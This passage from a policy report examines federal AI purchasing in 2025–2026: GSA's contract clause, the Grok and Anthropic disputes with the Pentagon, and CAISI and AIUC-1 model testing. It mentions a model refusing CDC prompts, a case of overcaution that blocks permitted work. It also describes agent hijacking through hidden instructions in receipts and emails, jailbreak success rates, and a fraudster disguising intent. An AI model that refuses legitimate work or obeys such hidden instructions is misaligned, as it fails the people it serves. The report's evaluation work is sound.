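| Removal costs after termination for cause | Contractor pays, with no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

In June, GSA made the central duty stricter. The revised clause required contractors to ensure that a model followed the principles, whereas the earlier version required "commercial efforts" to do so, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The revision dropped the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion but still banned manipulation in favor of "ideological dogmas".

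The government kept almost all of its testing right. It could still test without warning, using its own benchmarks, and had to disclose those benchmarks only if it cited biased AI as the reason for an adverse action. In return, contractors got written notice and a chance to fix a violation of the principles before they could owe removal costs.

Contractors also still had to evaluate outputs regularly against verified factual sources and, when asked, provide existing documents on known biases, limitations and testing methods. Because the document requirement covers only existing documents, a vendor that has never tested its assistant for prompt injection has none to provide on that subject, and the requirement does not oblige it to run the test.

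GSA kept a requirement that could also help detect deception. A system that retrieves documents or takes several steps must be able to summarize those steps and leave an auditable record. A loan officer could then check whether the assistant had opened the repair bill it claimed to have read. A software log of opened files is good evidence of this, but a summary written by the model could repeat its false account.

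The June draft dropped the ban on refusals and a license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". This was the most important change for misuse resistance. The government's license instead covered the commercially available features needed for the contract, so the government would generally receive a product with the vendor's usual safeguards.

The trial period in the March draft also changed. That draft called for contractors to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to a new model for 30 days before retiring the old one, or 15 days for a minor version. The June draft instead required 30 days' written notice before a contractor replaced or materially changed a model. With notice alone, the loan agency would know a change was coming but couldn't try the new model on its own questions first.

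### What industry objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no authority to issue a government-wide one.

Many commenters objected that the clause put duties on companies that could not carry them out. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement explained in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors integrate or use models made by others. They can't see the training data or change the model's weights, and the large developers sell on standard terms that a contractor cannot renegotiate. BSA, a software industry association, said contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to developers.

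The objection is right about how developers train their models. It is much weaker against tests of the finished product, because the contractor chooses the model, writes its instructions and connects it to the agency's documents. The coalition itself accepts that a contractor can document its prompts, validate its document retrieval and sample outputs. A company selling the loan assistant can ask it 500 questions about deadlines without anyone's permission, and switch models if too many answers are wrong.

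Another objection was that no language model is always truthful, so a flat duty to ensure truthfulness would put every contractor in breach. This is correct. The coalition proposed "commercially reasonable efforts" instead, and GSA adopted something close to that in the final clause. A maximum error rate would also have answered the objection, and it would have given the agency more information. A contract could require, for example, that the assistant answer no more than 2% of the agency's own questions wrongly. A "reasonable efforts" standard goes back to checking the vendor's process, because a contractor can show effort with training records and meeting notes regardless of what its assistant tells users.

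The coalition also complained that "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" are subjective, and asked for a better behavior test, using objective, testable criteria or an established evaluation framework. The June draft let a contractor show due diligence either by passing the clause's requirements on to its suppliers or by collecting attestations from them. In the same letter, the coalition asked for published documents such as SOC 2 reports, ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and FedRAMP packages to be enough, though these are a weaker kind of evidence. They are reasonable evidence that a supplier follows the clause's rules on data, but almost no evidence that it follows the rules on truthfulness or safety.

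Some of the data rules could even make behavior harder to monitor. To protect privacy, the June draft restricted contractors' staff from viewing government data in normal operation, and defined that data to include the model's outputs. The coalition asked whether this prohibited human review for safety, abuse or quality. It also objected that the government would own all feedback, and that contractors could not use feedback containing government data to improve their systems. The coalition overstated the problem by suggesting that a contractor could not repair a defect even without using government data. But a useful report of a wrong answer usually quotes the answer, which is government data, and a developer would have trouble fixing the error without those details.

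Nvidia warned that the clause would shut out publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because these publishers have no relationship with the government and could not accept the clause's duties. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," its chief external affairs officer wrote. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, likewise called the duties on open-weight developers unworkable.

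GSA largely agreed, and in the final clause only subcontractors that handle government data take on its duties. That rule is right for protecting data, since a publisher that never receives the loan files cannot leak them, but it fits model behavior badly. A model's tendency to obey hidden instructions comes largely from its developer's training, wherever the loan files are stored. If the assistant runs on a downloaded model, the model's developer has no duties to the agency under the clause, and the contractor has to find the model's weaknesses alone.

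### The clause in force

GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its acquisition regulations before completing a formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory on October 19, 2026, for new contracts it covers, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that GSA also planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule in an update scheduled for November 6. The clause remains policy in December 2026 unless GSA rescinds it or replaces it through rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. GSA had announced no dates for the rulemaking by early October.

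The clause covers purchases of language models, chatbots, agents and similar tools when the model is a material feature and handles government data. In June, GSA had exempted models inside common products such as word processors, but the final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. It does not cover conventional fraud scores. The bank regulators' April 2026 guidance has almost the opposite scope, covering fraud scores but excluding chatbots.

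*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the new standard for answers, which requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty remains. The government keeps its right to assess the model automatically for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and other factors. If the government terminates a $2 million order for cause, the contractor pays at most $500,000 toward removing the system.

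GSA removed the list of unbiased AI principles, but contractors must still provide documents and testing methods tied to those principles on request. GSA could not drop the subject entirely because the July 2025 executive order still bound agencies in October, as Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, pointed out in an interview for *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). She said the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

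In 2026, the White House also began reviewing models for security risks. Officials said in August that the review would cover only closed models for now, as Will reported, citing The New York Times. The review adds a government check on some of the models that agencies buy, but it is not a term of their contracts.

Civil liberties groups worried more about how officials would use the testing right than about whether they would run tests. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported evaluating models for bias but thought "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people and might become a pretext for rejecting a vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology still saw some room for political pressure, though less than in the earlier drafts.

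Their concern is reasonable, because the government chooses the factors and may suspend a model at any time. In June, suspension was still tied to performance issues that a contractor could fix. The government could reduce the danger by publishing the criteria and pass marks while keeping the questions secret. A vendor couldn't train its model on the answers, and an official who disliked a vendor would need a score below a published mark to justify a suspension.

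### Who will run the tests

On the five questions for any check, the testing right does better than anything in the guidance for banks or the questionnaire for insurers. The government can run the tests, choose which properties to cover, suspend a model that fails, and test again after an update. But the clause only "reserves the right" to do this. It does not require any agency to run a test or set a minimum passing score.

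A contracting officer at the loan agency is unlikely to have a benchmark ready. To create and maintain one, somebody has to write questions, agree on the correct answers and revise both when Congress changes the loan program. GSA's AI platform (USAi) or the government's specialist model evaluators could supply general tests of safety and bias, but the agency would still have to supply the questions about flood-loan deadlines.

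The agency would need such a test most when the model changes. The contractor must give notice within seven days of a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less accurate. In June, the coalition objected that a contractor often doesn't know about a change to another company's model unless the developer publishes release notes. The June wording also started the seven-day period only when the contractor identified the change, so a contractor that never tested its assistant might never have had to report one.

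An agency with its own benchmark would not have to wait for the notice. Suppose it asks the assistant 2,000 questions before an update and finds 60 wrong answers, or 3%. After the update it asks 2,000 comparable questions and finds 90, or 4.5%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 2,000 + 0.045 × 0.955 / 2,000) ≈ 0.6 percentage points,

so the rise of 1.5 points is about 2.5 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. The agency could ask the contractor to explain, or suspend the assistant while it looked at the 90 answers. Whether the rise is "material" enough to have required a notice is a matter for argument, since half as many errors again sounds serious and 95.5% correct sounds fine. The agency can avoid that argument by writing its own limit into the order before it buys.

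## Grok and Claude as federal purchases

The federal government's dealings with two AI vendors in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence of how much a model's known behavior matters to federal buyers. The government kept buying Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after public failures and warnings from its own officials. The Defense Department excluded Anthropic's model, Claude, although the department had no recorded complaint about how the version built for it performed. Anthropic had refused the department's contract terms, which xAI had accepted.

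### Grok's failures and contracts

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI apologized and blamed an update to the software around the model. If that explanation is correct, a test of the model alone would have missed the fault.

Six days later, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received the same kind of award, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The department had probably nearly decided on the xAI award before July 8, but it could have withheld it and asked for tests. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the time allowed for the four contracts.

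In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to question the choice of xAI. The same month, GSA (2025) announced an agreement that let any federal agency use Grok for 18 months for 42 cents. OpenAI was charging agencies $1 a year for ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025). The disaster-loan agency could have bought both chatbots for 18 months for less than $2 instead of choosing between them, so an order for Grok would be weak evidence of what the agency thought of Grok's behavior.

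In October, the consumer group Public Citizen and its allies asked OMB to suspend the agreement. Writing for the group, Branch (2025) argued in *US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI Undermines Its Own Rules* that the purchase broke the government's binding rules on AI safety and neutrality.

In early 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualized images, some of them of minors, and several jurisdictions opened investigations. An article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog argued that a system so easy to misuse could not count as well controlled, and that federal policy expects agencies to suspend AI whose risks they cannot reduce. Lawfare similarly argued that agencies must reassess a system when serious risks appear, rather than rely on an earlier approval.

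The images were new evidence, as the advocates said, but mainly about how well a consumer product resists misuse. An analyst who uses Grok to summarize shipping reports may never use the image feature. The failure is still evidence about how carefully xAI tests its products before release, which matters to every customer.

### What GSA's testers reportedly found

GSA had been running its own behavior tests since 2025. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that the agency had developed a red-teaming method that measured both performance and harm. A new safety team evaluated models for different tasks, and GSA approved them in "families". Among other things, it studied how well models withstood attacks and whether they would spread hate speech.

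After signing the Grok agreement, GSA kept the chatbot off its USAi platform while safety testing continued, according to Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*.

In late February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that federal officials had warned against Grok before the Pentagon approved it for classified work. Some press accounts have described the warning as a test team's finding that Grok was unfit for general federal use. According to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, GSA officials complained that Grok was overly compliant, open to manipulation and possibly out of line with government ethics standards. Futurism also reported that officials thought Grok was more vulnerable than other systems to data poisoning, and that the concerns reached the head of GSA, Ed Forst.

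An overly compliant model is a problem even when nobody attacks it. If a business owner mistakenly tells the loan assistant that Congress has extended the deadline, the assistant may agree and stop warning that time is short.

It is much less certain how bad Grok's results were. Both accounts rely on one newspaper's reporting, some of it from anonymous officials. "Open to manipulation" could mean that 5% of attacks on Grok succeeded or that 60% did, and either figure would mean little without results for Claude and ChatGPT on the same attacks. It is reasonable to believe that GSA's officials objected to Grok because of how it behaved, but "unfit" is a stronger claim that needs test scores to support it.

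GSA's agreement with xAI stayed in place, and the Pentagon went ahead with classified use of Grok. A model that is easy to manipulate is a poor choice for intelligence analysts, who read captured documents and intercepted messages that an enemy may have written. This weakens one possible defense of classified use, which is that GSA was judging Grok for ordinary office work across the government, while classified networks have trained users and give outsiders few ways to plant hostile text.

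GSA's tests had two strengths that most checks on regulated buyers' AI lack: the buyer ran them, and they covered attack and misuse. But the tests had little effect on the purchase, because GSA signed the agreement before it finished testing and a different department decided about classified use.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

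In fall 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language. xAI had agreed to similar language, according to the article in the AI Incident Database.

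The department's first argument was that a vendor that forbids a lawful use is making a decision that belongs to officials who answer to voters. On this view, Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, and the president and the defense secretary decide which lawful things the military does. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". After the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined in April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported.

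The department also had a practical worry. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked the operation to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

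In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made a moderate version of the department's argument. Thayer argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a vendor creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a mission-critical product.

Anthropic agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It defended each limit on different grounds. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei wrote that Anthropic based the proposals on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail. The company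 also said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose, and it offered to help the department move to another vendor.

The reliability argument is the stronger of Anthropic's two, because a developer has seen its model fail in ways a customer may not have. A test could also help settle it. The department could have shown Claude 10,000 images of vehicles, counted how often it mistook a farm truck for a troop carrier, and compared its error rate with that of trained soldiers. The surveillance argument is largely about what the law should forbid, which a test could not settle in the same way. Anthropic has no special authority on that question, though it may decline to sell a product for a purpose it thinks wrong.

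The department's worry about phone calls during an operation is serious and a good reason to choose another vendor. The government went on to argue that Anthropic would sabotage its software, but the worry does not by itself show that.

### From a contract dispute to a ban

Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The government later conceded that no statute supported that ban on contractors. In early March, the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and its chief information officer ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days.

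Each law has its own route to court, so Anthropic sued twice. The courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws define the risk differently.

The first law, Section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in her August 27 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that an open disagreement about contract terms is not that kind of risk. Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. As evidence, she cited an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, telling him "we are very close here" on a contract.

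The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its function. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion under this law. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The two judges held that the law requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. They also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that Anthropic had spoken publicly about AI safety for years without losing business and that the department acted only when the company refused a term the department considered essential. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing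 to Agree* (2026) reprints that part of the ruling.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", suggested that "manipulate" means something deceptive, which honest enforcement of a contract is not. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

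At the start of December 2026, Claude was excluded from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them. Lin's order protects Claude's sales to civilian agencies, and contractors may use it in work unrelated to the Pentagon. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal that order.

### Contract limits and the model's behavior

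It is easy to describe this as a fight over a model that refused military orders. Most of it concerned a document. Anthropic restricts the use of Claude in three ways:

- It trains the model to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons.
- In the commercial version, separate software watches for harmful activity and can step in. Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot affect the model's answers.
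- A usage policy lists what customers have agreed not to do.

The two disputed limits were in the usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called that policy "purely contractual" as applied to the department, because Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see how the department used Claude. During oral argument in the D.C. Circuit, a judge asked why Anthropic did not build the limit on autonomous warfare into the model. According to Courthouse News, Anthropic's lawyer answered that this was not currently possible because the model would need to detect whether a human was involved in the decision. For example, Claude would receive the same request to rank ten radar contacts by threat whether an officer will read the answer or a missile launcher will act on it.

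A behavior test would have revealed almost nothing about the disputed limits, because Claude would have given the same answers under Anthropic's terms as under terms allowing "any lawful use".

The D.C. Circuit majority connected the contract to the model's behavior. The judges noted that Anthropic builds refusals into Claude and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The district court described one such case from 2025, in which the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggested that the CDC was dissatisfied with the outcome.

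The CDC episode shows why buyers can disagree about misuse resistance. Refusing to explain how a pathogen spreads is sensible when a stranger asks but a defect when a government epidemiologist does. The government's concern here was refusals that get in the way of legitimate work. A buyer should test for those and for cases where the model helps when it should have refused.

Before the department approved a new Claude model for operational use, it and outside cloud providers tested the model's behavior with prompts that imitated real tasks, and compared the answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. Few of the buyers in banking, insurance or health care do as much. Claude had also passed demanding process checks, including FedRAMP authorization at the High level and an 18-month vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance, all with the usage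 limits in place. The department had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before the last days of the dispute.

The department answered that past tests do not cover future models. At first, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. After Anthropic gave evidence that it had no access to a deployed model, the government argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned". The D.C. Circuit majority took this risk seriously because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version and the department cannot keep an old one "trapped in amber".

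A developer that wanted to hide a flaw in a language model might well get it past a customer's tests, but that applies equally to Grok. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the difference was trust in the company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, as worried that "the model is still unpredictable". A department worried mainly about unpredictability would also have had reason to hesitate over Grok, which GSA's officials considered easy to manipulate.

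### What the two purchases say about demand

The Pentagon gave contract terms more weight than known behavior in both cases. It approved Grok for classified work despite the model's public failures and GSA's warnings. Claude's good record did not protect it after Anthropic refused a contract term. Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" in the same meeting where he threatened to exclude it.

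Other vendors will have noticed the cost of the refusal. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. One of its partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the FDA, which had no part in the dispute. More than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic to express doubts about doing business with it.

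Vendors learned that refusing the Pentagon's terms is expensive, but not that a model with weaker safeguards sells better, because the limits Anthropic defended did not change how Claude answers. A company could sign an "any lawful use" contract and still sell the model that best resists prompt injection and most honestly reports its own failures. But selling such a model would have gained the company little at the Pentagon in early 2026, which is the more worrying finding for anyone who hopes that buyers will reward safer models.

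Two purchases are too few to show how much federal buyers in general care about model behavior. Politics also played a large part. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Musk had been one of Trump's most prominent supporters and advisers. The chatbots cost agencies about a dollar, so price hardly affected the choice between them, though the low price made it easy to add Grok without much thought. The Pentagon contracts were worth "up to" $200 million, but that limit doesn't show how much the department spent or how its staff used each model.

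Capability also mattered, sometimes more than the label. In April 2026, while the government was defending the ban in court, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its powerful Mythos model. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. Until early 2026 the military had relied on Claude more than on Grok, although Anthropic and xAI had received the same kind of contract. Military staff may have preferred Claude because it was more reliable, more capable or simply the first to reach classified networks.

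GSA's decision to keep Grok off USAi is the best sign in either the Grok or the Claude case that federal buyers want good model behavior, because officials acted on a test and had no contract term to dispute. But the decision only delayed Grok on one platform, and any agency could still order it for 42 cents.

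## Three schemes that test the model itself

GSA had staff who could test Grok, but many banks, insurers and hospitals have nobody who could write such a test. They could rely on someone else's test instead. A federal testing center, a private certificate for AI agents and a pilot program in Singapore show how this could work. All three examine what the AI does when it runs, but none stops a regulated buyer from choosing a product that did badly, and buyers can see only some of the results.

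### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 the government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it did most of its published work under the name CAISI.

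In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared them with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standardized sets of test tasks. Most measured abilities such as fixing software or solving math problems. Others measured how the models respond to attack, which a bank would want to know about the model behind its refund agent.

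One set of attacks was agent hijacking, CAISI's term for prompt injection through emails, websites and other outside material that an agent reads, like the receipt with white text. In earlier work, CAISI tested for it with AgentDojo, a free framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates four settings, including a bank. The tester gives an agent simulated tools and an ordinary job, hides a malicious instruction in something the agent has to read, and checks whether the agent follows the instruction. Scoring needs little judgment because the tester can check, for example, whether a simulated payment was sent.

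R1-0528 resisted these attacks better than DeepSeek's other models. Even so, agents that used it followed the hidden instructions about 12 times as often, on average, as agents that used leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

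A bank also needs to know how often the better models fail, which a ratio doesn't show. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rates for one of the attacks. Agents using DeepSeek's older R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. If the refund agent were as easy to fool, 1,000 doctored receipts would produce 370 wrongful refunds with R1 and 40 with an American model. Even with the American model, a bank would want to limit what the agent can pay.

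CAISI also tested misuse resistance. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, and the American models to 8%.

There was some reason to suspect bias in these results. The White House had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates". But some of CAISI's later findings favored Chinese developers, which makes deliberate bias less likely. In May 2026, for example, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's new V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks.

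### CAISI's later evaluations

CAISI has not run the same tests on each model. Its published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025 include these:

| Model and developer | Published | Hijacking | Misuse resistance | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Ability, cost, censorship, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | No | No | Ability, censorship, adoption |
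| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | May 2026 | No | No | Ability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Ability |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | No | Cyberattacks only | Cyberattack ability |

A bank could therefore learn from CAISI how often Kimi K2 Thinking repeats Chinese government talking points, but not how often it follows a hidden instruction. A company that moved from R1-0528 to V4 Pro could not tell from the two reports whether the newer model was harder to hijack.

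The V4 Pro report does contain a useful warning about developers' own scores. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On the benchmarks CAISI had committed to in advance, some of them secret, it was closer to a model released eight months earlier. These benchmarks measure ability rather than safety, but buyers who rely on model cards trust developers' choice of tests for both.

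CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most informative report for a buyer. To test whether models could be hijacked, CAISI gave each one a simulated office and hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. Each attack was designed to make the model carry out one of four malicious tasks. CAISI started with 31 publicly available attacks and picked the most successful one for each combination of model, task and hiding place. It then measured that attack's success on a separate set of scenarios.

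Real attackers keep using whatever works, so an average over all 31 attacks would make a model look safer than it is. But scoring the best attack on the scenarios used to select it would overstate its success rate, so it has to be scored on fresh ones. Suppose each of the 31 attacks really works 10% of the time, and a tester tries each in 20 scenarios. About three times out of four, the best one would succeed in at least five of its 20 scenarios by luck alone, and the tester would report a rate of 25% or more.

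None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated red-teaming program to search for attacks tailored to each model. The program took more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than the other open-weight models, but fewer than it took to hijack the American closed models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so it is better evidence of how the models rank than of how many attempts an attacker would need at a bank.

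GLM-5.2 did less well on misuse. CAISI sent it 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused most of them both ways, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without an openly malicious purpose, it refused none. In a joint test, the British and American institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop this kind of work either (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

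That result should matter to the bank with the refund agent, because a fraudster who poses as a trainer preparing a course is also hiding the purpose of the request. A model that refuses only when someone states bad intentions would probably help the fraudster. CAISI also warns that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals. This matters a great deal for public safety but less for the bank, whose customers can send messages to the agent but cannot alter the model.

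The report is useful even to a bank that would never buy a Chinese model, because CAISI also ran the hijacking and misuse tests on publicly available versions of American models. But the results go out of date quickly. In September 2025, CAISI used Opus 4 as its Anthropic model for comparison, and by July 2026 the newest Anthropic model it had tested for safeguards was Opus 4.8.

### Whether buyers can see or use CAISI's results

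Most of CAISI's testing happens out of public view. In May 2026, it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models that were still unreleased. It has published far fewer reports. Developers can use the results to improve their products, and evaluators from across the government may take part in the testing, but hospitals and insurers have no access.

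Even if CAISI published everything, much of it would not apply to the version the bank is buying, which has its safeguards on. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that it can measure the most harm a model could do, which makes sense for national security.

The results do not bind buyers either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a center that makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps write voluntary standards and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. None of these roles gives it the power to approve or block a sale.

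CAISI's clearest link to purchasing is USAi, GSA's platform for federal employees. GSA offers it free to agencies so they can try chat, coding and summarizing tools from different developers before deciding what to buy. In an afternoon, the disaster-loan agency could use it to ask several models the same 50 questions about deadlines.

In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help GSA with the testing. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for methods to evaluate performance and security in agencies' real work, guidelines for testing before deployment, and tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA said the two would also produce checklists that other agencies "can use". Neither announcement requires agencies to use them or to reject a model that scores badly. GSA can keep a model off USAi, as it did with Grok, but agencies can buy elsewhere.

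A second Commerce Department office, the National AI Center, plans to work with GSA on evaluating AI for government use, according to Smith (2026), in *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*. The center also aims to connect American AI companies with federal agencies, and its interest in helping those companies make sales makes it an awkward choice to evaluate their products.

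CAISI also works with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for businesses and governments. In October 2026, Scale released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and tested roughly 30 models on it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

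Scale keeps the questions secret, which makes the scores more trustworthy. Buyers still have to interpret the scores carefully, because a more accurate model is more useful both to a federal chemist and to someone who wants to poison a person.

CAISI's future as a public source is doubtful. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, November 2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff answering to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence. If the center does not resume publishing, regulated buyers will have to look to private testers for recent results.

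### AIUC-1, a certificate with adversarial tests

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, owned by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software quality site, cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative of this one small company. Phil Venables, formerly Google Cloud's security chief, has called it "a SOC 2 for AI agents", although an AIUC-1 auditor, unlike a SOC 2 auditor, has to attack the product.

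The standard has more than 50 safeguards in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard, lists JP Morgan as another member, so at least one large regulated buyer has shown interest.

The security and reliability requirements are closest to model behavior. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, a page advertising readiness assessments, lists several. B001 covers adversarial robustness, B002 the detection of hostile inputs, B005 input filtering, and B009 agents that reveal too much in their outputs. D003 requires the vendor to restrict unsafe tool calls, and another requirement calls for outside testing of tool calls.

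For the refund agent, these requirements mix behavior tests with process checks. An auditor could confirm from the settings that the vendor has installed an input filter, but somebody has to upload a receipt with white text on it to find out whether the filter catches it. Similarly, for restrictions on tool calls, the vendor might show the auditor a rule that caps refunds at $100, while a tester would try to get $300 out of the agent in three payments.

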